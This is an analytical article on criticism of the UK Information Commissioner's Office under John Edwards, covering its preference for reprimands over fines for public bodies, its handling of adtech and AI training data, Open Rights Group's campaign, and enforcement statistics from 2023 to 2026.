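# Criticism of the UK Information Commissioner's Office under John Edwards as a weak enforcer on data and AI

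## The regulator, its powers and its change of policy under Edwards

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was the UK's data protection regulator until 30 September 2026, when a new body, the Information Commission, took over its work. John Edwards, a lawyer and former Privacy Commissioner of New Zealand, led the ICO from January 2022 until June 2026. During his term, campaigners accused the office of failing to enforce the law. They said it had largely replaced fines on public bodies with written reprimands that deterred nobody, and had let technology companies train AI on people's data with little resistance. Edwards answered that a fine on a hospital or council comes out of the budget for public services, so the victims of a data breach "get punished twice". He also said that the number and size of fines do not measure a regulator's effect.

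Open Rights Group (ORG), a UK digital rights campaign with more than 40,000 supporters, has led the criticism. Its *ICO Alternative Annual Report* (Ohrvik-Stott, Killock and delli Santi, 2024) reviewed the ICO's actions in the financial year 2023–24 and described the office as reluctant to use the powers Parliament had given it. Those powers differ greatly in what they oblige anyone to do, and much of the dispute is about these differences.

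### What the regulator can do

The ICO's main job was to enforce the UK GDPR, the main UK law on the use of personal data, which is information about an identifiable living person. Parliament retained this law from the EU after Brexit and has since amended it. The ICO also oversaw freedom of information law, under which it could order a public body to deal properly with a request but could not fine it. Its data protection powers ranged from sending a letter to bringing a criminal prosecution, and the Information Commission now holds all of them.

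The ICO's mildest power is to warn an organisation that something it intends to do with personal data is likely to break the law. A warning is not binding, and the recipient has no right of appeal. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues point out that the ICO did not publish comprehensive figures on warnings, so outsiders cannot tell how often it gave them.

A reprimand is a written finding that an organisation broke data protection law. It carries no fine, and draft ICO guidance quoted by the law firm Mills & Reeve says it "does not impose any legally binding obligations" and is generally meant for less serious infringements. The ICO normally tells the organisation in advance and gives it 21 days to argue against the reprimand. Once the reprimand is issued, the organisation cannot appeal. The relevant part of the Data Protection Act 2018, *Part 6 Enforcement* (2018), lists the notices that a recipient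 can challenge at a tribunal, and the list includes neither warnings nor reprimands.

A reprimand can embarrass its recipient. The ICO typically publishes it, and Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues call the lack of an appeal controversial for that reason. The ICO committed to publishing reprimands in response to a freedom of information request by Jon Baines, a data protection specialist, which revealed a history of undisclosed reprimands to public authorities.

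An enforcement notice is a binding order that can require an organisation to change how it uses personal data, stop a use altogether, or grant a person's request about their own data by a set date. In an urgent case the deadline can be as short as 24 hours. The ICO used such a notice to make Serco, an outsourcing company, stop monitoring its workers with fingerprint scans and facial recognition. The recipient can appeal to the tribunal, and can appeal again if the regulator later refuses to vary or cancel the notice. An organisation that ignores the order risks a fine, as the ICO's *Draft data protection fining guidance* sets out. Ignoring a reprimand carries no such penalty, although the regulator may treat the organisation more harshly if it breaks the law again.

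A fine does not by itself require an organisation to change its practices, so the ICO can impose one in addition to its other measures or instead of them, according to its *The role and powers of the commissioner*. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The 4% limit applies once turnover exceeds £437.5 million, so the largest technology companies could be fined billions of pounds. An organisation can appeal against the fine as a whole or only against its size.

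Prosecution covers a narrow range of misconduct, most of it deliberate or reckless, such as obtaining or selling personal data without the permission of the organisation that holds it, or destroying evidence that the regulator has demanded. Criminal courts hear these cases and any appeals against conviction.

Before using any of these powers the regulator has to find out what happened, and it can compel organisations to cooperate. An information notice obliges an organisation to hand over information. An assessment notice obliges it to let inspectors examine its equipment, documents and working practices. Under draft procedural guidance from the ICO (2025), an organisation generally gets at least 28 days to comply with an assessment notice, but the period can be under seven days in an urgent case where the regulator suspects a breach or an offence. An appeal suspends the demand unless the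 demand is urgent. The regulator can also require the organisation to commission, and pay for, a report by an outside expert. One reason the draft gives for ordering such a report is that the case is so technically complex that the regulator lacks the specialist skills at the time, which could easily be true of an investigation of an AI developer.

The ICO chooses among these measures largely at its own discretion. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues list about ten considerations that shaped its choice, including the seriousness of the breach, the organisation's record, the likely effect on the rest of its sector, and the ICO's own limited resources. They complain that nobody had ranked these considerations, so the ICO could pick whichever ones justified a decision it had already made. The right of appeal may also influence the choice, because organisations can challenge fines and enforcement notices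 before the tribunal, but not reprimands.

### The growth duty and PECR

Under the Deregulation Act 2015 the ICO, like other UK regulators, had a "growth duty" to have regard to economic growth when it used its powers. This required it to weigh growth before acting, but did not put growth first or forbid a penalty because it would cost a company money. The duty left open how much weight growth should get, and Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues count that ambiguity among the things that distracted the ICO from enforcement. They also read the duty as requiring the regulator to prevent unfair competition, which arises when a company gains an advantage by ignoring data protection law that its rivals obey.

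In its advertisement for the new body's chair, *Information Commission Chair* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also asks the holder to consider the government's priorities, "including promoting economic growth", and to show commitment to regulation that keeps burdens low while protecting individual rights.

A separate set of rules, the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR), covers nuisance calls, spam and cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's device. The ICO can issue fines and enforcement notices under PECR much as it can under the UK GDPR, and recipients can appeal against both. In November 2023, the ICO warned 53 of the UK's 100 most visited websites that they faced enforcement action unless they made cookies easy to refuse.

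PECR matters here mainly because it can distort a count of fines. The ICO's totals include penalties for cold calling as well as for losing customers' records, but only the penalties for lost records are evidence of how it enforced the UK GDPR. According to Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues, nearly all of the ICO's actions against private companies in 2023–24 concerned spam, cold calls and junk mail.

### Why data protection law covers AI training

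The regulator's authority over AI comes from general data protection law. Developers train language models and image generators on very large collections of text and pictures, much of it copied from the web. A good part of this material, including photographs, forum posts, news reports and social media profiles, is about identifiable people and is therefore personal data. Under the UK GDPR, developers need a legal ground for each use of it, including collecting it, storing it and training a model on it.

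Consent is one such ground, but a company that has copied the posts of millions of strangers cannot realistically ask them all. The most important ground for AI training is therefore legitimate interests, which allows an organisation to use personal data without consent if it meets three conditions. It must be pursuing a genuine and lawful interest, which can be commercial. Using the data must be necessary for that interest, so the organisation fails the test if it could reasonably achieve the same thing in a less intrusive way. And the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the organisation's own.

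The organisation does this weighing itself before it starts, and does not need a licence from the regulator. The regulator's role is to object afterwards if it thinks the organisation got the balance wrong. How well this system works therefore depends largely on how readily the regulator checks and what it does when it disagrees.

### The public sector approach

In June 2022, about five months into his term, Edwards wrote an open letter to public authorities setting out a new enforcement policy, usually called the public sector approach. He needed no legislation because he was using his own discretion over fines. The ICO was then a "corporation sole", a legal form in which one office-holder has all the statutory powers.

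The ICO said it would fine public bodies only in the most serious cases and would make more use of warnings, reprimands and enforcement notices. Where it considered a fine, it would state the amount the case would otherwise have attracted, so that other organisations could see what similar conduct might cost them. It also promised to work more closely with public bodies to prevent breaches. The government agreed to set up a group of senior officials from across Whitehall to encourage better data protection. The ICO described these changes as a two-year trial.

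The ICO applied the policy at once to two cases from 2019. In one, the Tavistock and Portman NHS Foundation Trust, which runs a gender identity clinic for adults, had sent patients two emails without hiding the recipients' addresses. The emails exposed 1,781 addresses, and anyone who read them could tell that the recipients were patients of the clinic. The ICO found that the trust had made similar, smaller mistakes in 2017 and had not applied the lessons across the organisation. It cut the fine by about 90%, from £784,800 to £78,400.

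NHS Blood and Transplant had released untested software into the system that matches donated organs to patients. For a week the system failed to match five people on the non-urgent list with livers that might have been available to them. The ICO found no evidence of long-term harm and described the organisation's data protection systems as good. Edwards issued a reprimand instead of the £749,856 fine that the organisation would have received under the old approach.

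The policy applied only to the public sector and left the law and the maximum fine unchanged. Private companies, including AI developers, stayed under the ordinary approach. Complaints that the ICO was soft on technology companies are therefore about how it used its general discretion, which the public sector policy does not explain or excuse.

The two-year trial ended in the summer of 2024. After a review and a public consultation, Edwards announced in 2025 that the policy would continue (Local Government Lawyer, *Information watchdog to continue with its public sector approach*). At the same time, the ICO clarified which organisations the policy covers and when it might still fine them.

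### After Edwards

Edwards's five-year term began on 3 January 2022, according to New Law Journal's *Edwards confirmed as next Information Commissioner* (2021). He resigned on 19 June 2026 after an independent investigation into his workplace conduct upheld multiple allegations against him, as the responsible minister, Lisa Nandy, later told Parliament in *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance* (2026). The investigation was not about enforcement. Edwards disputed aspects of the process but acknowledged that some of his attempts at humour had caused offence, according to Business Quarter's *Information watchdog lifts NDA barriers to review* (2026).

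The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which Parliament had passed a year before the resignation. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport states in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) that the regulator's role, responsibilities and powers are unchanged. But a board now takes collective responsibility for decisions that one person used to make, so it is up to the board whether to keep the public sector approach. Paul Arnold, who was the ICO's deputy chief executive when Edwards arrived, is interim chief executive and sits with seven non-executive members.

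The board had no permanent chair as of late November 2026. Edwards had been due to chair it until his term ended, according to the law firm CMS. DSIT advertised the post in July and expected to finish interviews by 6 November, after which the preferred candidate must appear before a parliamentary committee. Business Quarter reported on 24 November that recruitment was continuing. Two days later, DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026) described a board of seven non-executives and an interim chief executive but did not mention a chair.

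That announcement concerned a review led by Karon Monaghan KC, a barrister who specialises in employment and equality law. The government had promised the review in July because the investigation of Edwards had examined only his conduct, not the wider organisation. Nandy told Parliament that the review covers the regulator's culture, how it handles concerns that people raise, its leadership and governance, and its relationship with DCMS. She did not list enforcement or say that the review would judge whether the ICO fined too little or was too lenient with AI companies, though Monaghan might touch on enforcement when she examines how the organisation holds its leaders to account. Monaghan is due to report in the first quarter of 2027, and Nandy has said that the report will be public.

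## Reprimands or fines: the critics' case and Edwards's defence

Edwards and his critics agreed that the ICO should change how organisations handle data, but disagreed about whether a published reprimand can do that without a fine or binding order.

### Whether reprimands deter

An organisation that ignores a reprimand risks bad publicity and, in theory, harsher treatment next time, but the critics say the harsher treatment rarely comes. Their best example is the ICO's handling of subject access requests, which people make to see the data an organisation holds about them, often because they are in a dispute with an employer or want to know why the police investigated them. According to Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues, the ICO began pressing Plymouth City Council, Devon and Cornwall Police and Dorset Police to clear their backlogs of these requests in 2018. Six years later, when some people in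 Plymouth were waiting up to two years for an answer, it sent each of the three a "final reprimand". Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues want Parliament to bar the ICO from reprimanding the same organisation twice, so that it would have to respond to any further breach with a stronger measure.

On 21 November 2025, ORG and 72 other signatories asked Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, to open an inquiry into the ICO. Signatories to the letter, Open Rights Group's *Information Commissioner's Performance* (2025), included campaign groups such as Big Brother Watch and the Good Law Project, law professors such as David Erdos of Cambridge and Paul Bernal of the University of East Anglia, barristers such as Hugh Tomlinson KC, and data protection managers and consultants. The managers and consultants see from the inside what organisations worry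 about, so their view carries some weight, although consultants also get more business when their clients fear the regulator.

The signatories suggested that organisations were moving resources away from compliance because they knew the ICO would not pursue them. They inferred this from reported breaches and complaints rising while formal action fell, and cited the ICO's refusal to investigate the Afghan data leak as the worst example of its leniency. They had no direct evidence of what organisations were spending on compliance, or why, so this part of their case is a guess about incentives, though a reasonable one.

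Edwards argued that reprimands work by affecting reputations, provided they are public. In *How the ICO enforces a new strategic approach to regulatory action* (2022), he announced that the ICO would publish every reprimand issued since that January unless it had a good reason not to. In his *Statement on the public sector approach* (2024), he listed some of the changes that had followed, including an NHS trust that stopped sending bulk emails containing sensitive information and a council that updated its procedures to prevent improper disclosure of children's information. Public authorities also told the ICO during its review of the policy that publication was an effective deterrent, mainly because it damaged their reputation.

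This argument has some merit. Public managers do not pay their organisation's fines, but a public finding that the organisation broke the law may hurt them personally. When the MP Martin Wrigley suggested that a reprimand was "career-limiting", Edwards replied "It can be", according to the transcript of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Information and data security across government* (2025). But the evidence of deterrence comes largely from public bodies, which have an interest in a policy that spares them fines. Edwards also acknowledged that organisations outside central government had shown "limited awareness", and reprimands cannot deter managers who have never heard of them.

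Some of ORG's evidence is also weak. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues describe West Midlands Police as a repeat offender that a reprimand had failed to deter. The force had mixed up the records of a crime victim and a suspect, and its officers went to the wrong address over a serious safeguarding concern. Those errors date from 2020 to 2022, and the ICO issued its reprimand in 2024, too late to deter them. The backlogs are better evidence because the ICO had been pressing those authorities for years. But a police force without enough staff to answer requests might not answer them faster under threat of a fine.

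Edwards had other evidence that cooperation works. In a letter to Onwurah, the ICO (2025) reported that its auditors had worked with 80 public bodies since April 2023 and made 1,981 recommendations. The bodies accepted more than 95% of these at least in part, and by the follow-up stage they had carried out or started more than 98% of those they had accepted. The figures show that public bodies usually take an auditor's advice, but not that they have fewer breaches afterwards.

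In an ICO blog post, *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025), Edwards added that he could approach senior officials, involve select committees or take concerns to Parliament, and that these methods "often deliver more than fines". Three weeks earlier, Onwurah had opened the hearing at which Edwards gave evidence by complaining that the government had failed to send a minister. If a select committee has trouble getting a minister to attend, it is a doubtful substitute for a legal order, and it is also unlikely to spend much time on one council's backlog.

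### Who pays for a public body's fine

Edwards said he came to argue that fining public bodies harms victims a second time, through poorer services, after a recommendation to fine an NHS trust led him to ask how the trust was funded. In the open letter the ICO (2022) published that June, he also pointed out that a fine on a public body does not affect shareholders or individual directors as it would in the private sector.

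Edwards had a different argument for central government, where a department's fine goes to the Treasury in what he called a "money-go-round". Wrigley agreed on this point, telling the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a £350,000 fine on the Ministry of Defence was "completely trivial".

The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because a fine cannot both take money from services and leave everyone's finances unchanged. Edwards largely avoided the contradiction by applying the first argument to hospitals and councils and the second to Whitehall. But a department that has to find £10 million within a fixed budget will have less to spend on other things, even if the state as a whole is no poorer. The fine is pointless only if the Treasury makes up the difference. Otherwise, it may well harm services, but it may also deter breaches.

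Edwards said there was "very little evidence" that fines on their own produce better outcomes. When someone used freedom of information law to ask what evidence he had relied on, the ICO (2023) cited his listening tour, its internal analysis, and academic research on cooperative regulation led by Christopher Hodges of Oxford. The requester also asked about consultation before the policy began, and the ICO disclosed a paper for its executive team dated 10 February 2022, about five weeks after Edwards took office.

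A lack of evidence that fines work does not show that reprimands do. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues say the ICO should use all its powers against public bodies "until and unless it can prove" that something else substantially improves compliance. Each side, in effect, asks the other to prove its case. ORG seems to have the stronger argument, since Parliament gave the ICO the power to fine public bodies and Edwards chose to largely set it aside.

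ORG also accuses the ICO of inconsistency. In April 2024 the ICO fined a charity, the Central YMCA. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues argue that if a fine on a hospital hurts its patients, a fine on a charity must also hurt the people it helps, and that charities often have less financial security than publicly funded bodies. The "money-go-round" does not explain the difference either, because a charity cannot expect the Treasury to replace what it pays.

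This is a fair point, but it does not show how the ICO should have resolved the inconsistency. It could have stopped fining charities instead of fining more hospitals. It could also have accepted that fines hurt the people an organisation serves and imposed small ones anyway, as it did when it cut the Tavistock trust's fine by 90%. When a reporter asked about ORG's analysis, the ICO pointed to an earlier statement, according to Computer Weekly's *ORG urges ICO to revise public sector enforcement approach*. In that statement, the ICO (2024) said it was still fining public bodies "where appropriate" and using other tools to avoid diverting money from where it was most needed. The statement predates ORG's report by five months and does not deal with the Central YMCA or the "final reprimands".

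Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues suggest that Parliament could soften the effect of fines by spending part of the income on better data protection in the public sector or on compensation for victims. Compensation would answer only half of Edwards's objection, because victims would get something but a fined hospital would still have less to spend on its patients. Spending the money on data protection looks more promising. If Parliament returned a fine to the body that paid it, on condition that it was spent on fixing that body's systems, the service would keep the money, though its managers could not choose how to use it.

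The double-punishment argument does not apply to enforcement notices, because obeying one costs a hospital only what it should already be spending to comply with the law. Edwards, who had promised to use these notices more, told MPs that they let the ICO "get down into the nitty-gritty" of what an organisation must do. It is hard to see why the three authorities with long-standing backlogs got a "final reprimand" instead of an order to clear them by a set date. On backlogs generally, Edwards's ICO blog post pointed to Scotland, where the regulator's work with local authorities had helped almost half of them reach at least 90% compliance on subject access requests, though this leaves more than half below that level.

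A public body that ignores an enforcement notice can be fined, which is a difficulty for the critics because the fine would again punish victims twice. But open defiance of a legal order would surely count among the "most egregious cases" for which Edwards had kept fines.

### The Department for Education and the Post Office

In *The ICO's collaborative approach shows multi-million pound fines aren't the only route* (2023), Edwards defended the policy with the example of the Department for Education, which keeps a database of 28 million pupils' learning records. In 2020 the department told the ICO that an employment screening firm had used the database to check whether people opening online gambling accounts were 18. An ICO audit had found that the department was not prioritising data protection, and the ICO made 138 recommendations, more than 60% of them urgent or high priority. The ICO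 issued a reprimand in November 2022, and Edwards said that the department could have faced a £10 million fine under the old policy.

Edwards defended the decision by arguing that the Department for Education (DfE) had already fixed the problem. He said in his 2022 speech that an enforcement notice "would have simply told the DfE to do what they had already done". He called the published £10 million figure a "tariff" for anyone tempted to save money by neglecting compliance.

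This is a convincing reason for not issuing an enforcement notice, if the repairs were as thorough as Edwards said. It is a weaker reason for not imposing a fine, which penalises what an organisation has already done and warns others. The ICO normally treats good conduct after a breach as grounds for reducing a fine, not for cancelling it. It cut British Airways' £30 million fine by £6 million for mitigating factors, according to Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues. The "tariff" was also an odd signal, because a private company might take £10 million as a real warning, but another government department could reasonably conclude that it would pay nothing for a comparable failure.

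Edwards said cooperation had brought "positive change" at the department over the previous two years. But for more than half of that time, the old policy was still in force and the department could expect a large fine. The case therefore does not show that cooperation would have worked as well without that threat.

After the November 2025 letter, the ICO reprimanded the Post Office for unlawfully publishing the identities of victims of the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office had relied on faulty accounting software to accuse innocent branch managers of theft and fraud. The ICO did not regard the breach as "egregious", an assessment that Mariano delli Santi, legal and policy officer at Open Rights Group (ORG), called "ludicrous" in the group's *The ICO Fails to Take Action over the Post Office Horizon Scandal*. He said that the people exposed had already suffered wrongful convictions,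 prison and bankruptcy, and that at least thirteen had taken their own lives. ORG wanted an enforcement notice "at the bare minimum" and repeated its call for an inquiry.

Under the test Edwards applied to the Department for Education, a notice would have been worthwhile only if the Post Office still had something to put right. Delli Santi's objection to the word "egregious" is harder to answer. In 2022 Edwards said the ICO would fine for breaches that cause, or could cause, the most harm to people. The Post Office's exposure of people it had already wronged so badly looks like a strong candidate for a fine.

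### Large companies and the cost of litigation

Edwards's open letter implied that fining a company does not punish its victims, since he contrasted public bodies with companies whose shareholders and directors feel a fine. He never claimed otherwise. In his speech he cited Easylife, a catalogue retailer that the ICO had fined £1.35 million for making assumptions about its customers' medical conditions and selling them products to match. He therefore needed other reasons for seldom imposing large fines on technology companies.

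Edwards told The Times, in an interview quoted by Computer Weekly, that big fines in Europe tend to lead to long legal battles that drain a regulator's resources. He said he preferred to engage with companies and did not believe that "the quantum or volume of fines is a proxy for impact".

TikTok was his main example of the delays. In April 2023 the ICO fined the company £12.7 million for using the data of children under 13 without their parents' consent. TikTok disputed the ICO's power to impose the fine, lost at the first tribunal and obtained permission to appeal. The next hearing was due in May 2026, more than three years after the fine. In his letter to Onwurah, published by the ICO, Edwards wrote that even if the ICO won, the case might go on to the Court of Appeal and would then have to return to the first tribunal, which had not yet considered the substance. Meanwhile TikTok had appealed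 against a demand for information in a separate investigation into how it recommends videos to children, and the tribunal put that appeal on hold until the appeal over the fine was decided.

These delays are a real problem, but they don't only affect fines. TikTok's second appeal is against a request for information. Experian, a credit reference agency, challenged an enforcement notice and got several parts of it struck down. The Upper Tribunal dismissed the ICO's appeal in April 2024. If the risk of litigation is a good reason for the ICO to avoid fines, it is also a reason to avoid all its other binding powers, and the companies that can afford the most lawyers would get the gentlest treatment. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues think that something like this has happened and that earlier defeats made the ICO timid. They partly blame the tribunals, and recommend that the ICO review the cases it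 lost to find out why.

Edwards had a stronger case when he said that the size of a fine is a poor measure of its effect. Two of ORG's own foreign examples partly support him. France fined Google €150 million over misleading cookie banners, and Google then added a button to reject all tracking. Belgium fined the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, only €250,000, but also ordered it to correct the system behind many cookie banners, and the bureau changed its rules. The Belgian case suggests that a binding order can achieve much of what a very large fine can, but it doesn't support replacing orders with persuasion.

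### Adtech and "consent or pay"

ORG's longest-running complaint about private companies concerns adtech, the technology that chooses which advertisements each person sees online. As a page loads, an automated auction sends data about the visitor to companies bidding to show an advertisement. Jim Killock of ORG and the academic Michael Veale complained to the ICO about this in 2018. In June 2019 the ICO reported serious breaches of data protection law across the industry. Six months later it was "encouraged" by companies' steps and had agreed a set of principles with the Interactive Advertising Bureau, according to ITPro's *ICO faces legal action over 'failure to regulate' adtech industry*, but ORG threatened to sue the ICO.

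delli Santi (2026), in *Wanted*, quotes more recent ICO advice to the government that many of the problems it identified in 2019 "still exist today". By the ICO's own account, then, years of engagement had not fixed them. This is probably the best evidence against relying on engagement with private companies. But Edwards inherited the problem, and delli Santi himself says that the ICO's timidity existed in similar forms under the previous commissioner and "long beforehand". The adtech case shows that Edwards continued a habit of leniency, not that he started it.

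A newer dispute concerns "consent or pay", a model in which a website or app asks users either to accept tracking for advertising or to pay a fee. The legal question is whether people consent freely if refusing costs them money. According to delli Santi, the ICO approved Meta's use of the model in the UK against its own guidance, although the EU had deemed Meta's practice unlawful under equivalent rules. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues say that as recently as 2024, Facebook was making UK users accept profiling as part of its terms of service, with no way to refuse. A paid option gives users more choice than that, but less than ORG says the law requires.

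### The independence criticism and ORG's five demands

ORG blames much of this softness on ministers. In *The ICO isn't doing its job* (2026), delli Santi says the advertisement for Edwards's post called for a commissioner who would support the government's "deregulatory agenda". A cross-party group of 30 MPs and peers asked ministers to restart the recruitment without such criteria. After Edwards took office, delli Santi writes, the ICO toned down its criticism of the government's plans to loosen data protection law and became the only regulator to support them fully. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the National Data Guardian were among the bodies that raised concerns.

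Delli Santi also says that Edwards "capitulated" to government demands by making pledges on economic growth. The regulator made these pledges openly in January 2025. A year later, the ICO (2026) reported to the government on its progress, saying that it took its responsibility to support innovation and growth "extremely seriously". The two sides disagree only on whether this was proper. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues quote official guidance that the growth duty "does not legitimise non-compliance" with a regulator's other duties. If so, growth pledges are harmless unless they lead the regulator to tolerate a breach. The signatories of the November 2025 letter said that the ICO had proposed to tolerate breaches in online advertising for the sake of growth.

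The ICO also signed a memorandum of understanding with the government, which ministers described as a move towards "partnership rather than opposition", according to delli Santi. Edwards had told MPs in October 2025 that a draft of the memorandum was based on undertakings he had obtained from ministers to raise standards across Whitehall. Both accounts could be right, since an agreement of this kind may get ministers to take data protection more seriously and also make it more awkward for the regulator to punish the government.

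ORG's last explanation is that senior ICO staff often leave to work in the industries they used to regulate, which gives them a reason not to antagonise those industries. But delli Santi names nobody, links no lenient decision to a later job, and gives no example of a minister asking the ICO to drop a fine. The argument that the ICO lacks independence is therefore circumstantial, and it cannot explain the failure to act on adtech before Edwards's appointment. Court defeats and limited resources, which ORG also mentions, may explain as much of the weak enforcement.

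In May 2026 ORG launched a petition, Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO*, with five demands. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, who oversees how the police in Scotland use biometric data, signed it, as the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner signs petition to reset the ICO* records. The demands are:

- People could appeal to the Information Tribunal, free of charge, when the regulator closes their complaint.
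- The law would make enforcement, including investigating complaints and remedying breaches, the regulator's primary responsibility.
- Parliament would appoint the commissioner, with legal protection against government interference.
- Senior leaders could not take jobs in regulated industries for five years after leaving.
- Public interest groups such as ORG could bring challenges on the public's behalf.

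These demands include no mention of fines and no call for the new Information Commission to drop the public sector approach. In 2024 ORG wanted the ICO to use its full powers against public bodies. By 2026 ORG was concentrating on who appoints the regulator and who can challenge it, presumably believing that changes there would lead to more enforcement.

The right of appeal would probably make the most difference. According to Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues, the tribunal takes a narrow view of its role and examines only how the regulator handled a complaint. Someone who thinks the outcome was wrong generally has to seek judicial review, which is too expensive and complicated for most people. A company can appeal against its fine, but the people whose data it misused have no comparable way to challenge a decision to do nothing.

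## What the enforcement record and the Afghan data leak show

The ICO's formal enforcement fell steeply in the middle of Edwards's term. It recovered in his last full year, but almost entirely through large fines on companies. Public bodies still received very few penalties.

### How much the ICO enforced

Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues counted 83 data protection actions in the ICO's published records for 2023–24: 23 fines, 23 enforcement notices and 37 reprimands. Public bodies received one of the fines, two of the enforcement notices and 28 of the reprimands. They write that private companies received 21 fines, but the itemised list contains 22, of which 21 were for nuisance marketing. The other was TikTok's £12.7 million fine, which made up about four-fifths of the total value of the ICO's fines that year.

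The following year, UK GDPR investigations fell from 285 to 43 and the ICO issued no UK GDPR enforcement notices, according to Erdos (2025) in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*. It issued two UK GDPR fines, £750,000 to the Police Service of Northern Ireland and £3,076,320 to Advanced Computer Software Group, according to SCL's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25*, a summary for technology lawyers.

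Most of the table's figures for the first two years come from Erdos. Those for 2025–26 come mainly from *The ICO at a turning point*, an article by Bishop, Llewellyn and other lawyers at Stephenson Harwood, and from the *Objective 1* and *Performance overview* sections of the ICO's last annual report.

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR fines | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Total value of UK GDPR fines | £13m | £3.8m | £32.4m |
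| Reprimands | 31 | 9 | 7 |
| PECR fines | 26 | 9 | 10 |
| Breaches reported to the ICO | 11,680 | 12,412 | 17,431 |
| Share of reported breaches investigated | 6% | 3% | 2% |

Erdos counts 31 reprimands for 2023–24 and ORG counts 37, so the table is a better guide to the trend than to exact numbers. Erdos's two investigation figures both fell, but they must count different things, because 3% of 12,412 breach reports would be about 370 investigations, not 43.

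The fall in reprimands is the most awkward part of this record for Edwards, because his policy was supposed to replace fines on public bodies with other measures. It did so during the two-year trial. The ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024) reports about 77 reprimands in that period, 54% more than in the previous two years, with 80% going to the public sector. But reprimands then fell to nine and seven a year, and the two enforcement notices issued in 2025–26 did little to offset the drop.

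The ICO's company fines in 2025 and 2026 count against the critics, because they make it hard to describe the regulator as unwilling to penalise private companies. It fined Reddit £14.47 million for unlawfully using the data of children under 13, and Capita, an outsourcing company, £14 million over a cyber-attack. Capita received a security alert within 10 minutes of the attack's start but took 58 hours to isolate the infected device. The ICO also fined the genetic testing company 23andMe £2.31 million, the password manager LastPass £1.23 million and the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur £247,590.

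One year's increase may not be a trend, however. Reddit and Capita account for almost 90% of the total, and Bishop and colleagues note that the increase could simply reflect several investigations ending in the same year. Police Scotland is the only public body whose fine the ICO describes. It paid £66,000 for extracting the entire contents of a phone belonging to someone who had reported an alleged crime.

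The ICO has issued far fewer fines than some regulators abroad, but its treatment of public bodies is less unusual. Erdos points out that Germany and Spain each issued more than 200 fines in the year when the ICO issued two, although the ICO, with about 1,000 staff, is probably the best-resourced data protection authority in the world. The ICO found that over a third of countries in the European Economic Area do not fine public bodies at all and another third reduce their fines.

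People who complain to the ICO rarely see formal action. The ICO's *Post-implementation review annexes* (2024) reports that in the 18 months before the trial, the ICO handled 18,297 complaints about public bodies and took regulatory action on one. In the next 18 months it handled 18,885 and took regulatory action on none. These figures exclude cases that began with a breach report, which the ICO counts separately. They suggest that Edwards's policy made little difference to complainants, who could already expect informal action at best.

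The ICO did get slower at answering complaints under Edwards. According to Erdos, the share of complainants who had no response within 90 days rose from about 15% in 2023–24 to 70% in 2024–25, while complaints rose by only 6.5%. Rising demand is a more plausible explanation for delays in 2025–26, when complaints rose from 42,315 to 76,743. The ICO's *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026) gives a backlog of 31,321 open cases at the end of March 2026. In that quarter, the ICO answered 23.2% of complaints within 90 days, against a target of 80%.

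### Whether data protection got worse

The ICO's economists reviewed the public sector trial. They had not helped to design or run it, but they worked for the commissioner whose policy it was. They gathered views from more than 150 people outside the ICO, mostly chief operating officers and the data protection officers who oversee compliance in their organisations. They also surveyed data protection officers in central government at the start and end of the trial.

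About a third of respondents thought the ICO's increased engagement had improved compliance, and about a third saw no improvement. Nearly half of the data protection officers in central government reported new or better procedures. Outside central government, where the ICO had engaged much less with organisations, several said the weaker threat of fines had made it harder to argue for resources. Some public bodies believed the ICO had stopped regulating them. The economists concluded that the trial "isn't a straightforward success or failure".

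The complaints about resources come closest to direct evidence for ORG's claim that organisations put less into compliance when they do not expect a penalty. The people who complained had their own budgets and influence at stake, but so did those in central government who gave favourable answers.

The economists also found that the ICO had imposed four fines on public bodies, totalling £1.2 million, and that the total could have reached £23.2 million without the policy. Public bodies may therefore have saved up to £22 million, which matters if fines do damage services, but the saving does not show whether they protected people's data any better.

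Open Rights Group (ORG) relies more on two other figures from the review. Public bodies reported an average of 1,136 breaches a quarter before the policy and 1,267 during it, a rise of 11%. Complaints about public bodies rose by 8%, from about 3,050 a quarter to about 3,290. In its letter to Onwurah, ORG described this as part of a "strong correlation" between the lack of formal action and a surge in breaches.

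The figures don't support that conclusion. The rise in complaints was not statistically significant, so ordinary variation could account for it. The rise in breach reports was significant, but a breach report shows only that an organisation noticed a problem and told the ICO. Better-trained staff may report more breaches, and a careful organisation can still suffer a cyber-attack. The ICO also applied the policy to the whole public sector at once, so there was no control group and nobody knows how many breaches public bodies would have reported under the old policy.

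Later figures show how misleading such a correlation can be. In 2025–26 the value of UK GDPR fines rose more than eightfold and the number of breaches reported across all sectors rose by 40%, but the increase in fines is unlikely to have caused the increase in breaches.

Central government departments and agencies, where the ICO concentrated its engagement, reported 220 breaches in the year before the trial, 169 in its first year and 200 in its second, while reports from the wider public sector rose. Edwards's supporters could use these figures to make a similar argument, but the numbers are small, and fewer reports need not mean less harm. Think Digital Partners' *Central government data security failings exposed* (2024) cites an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in which the number of people potentially affected by central government breaches rose from 70 million in 2022 to 195 million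 in 2023. The 2023 total is several times the UK population, so it must count many people more than once, and some of the incidents were near misses.

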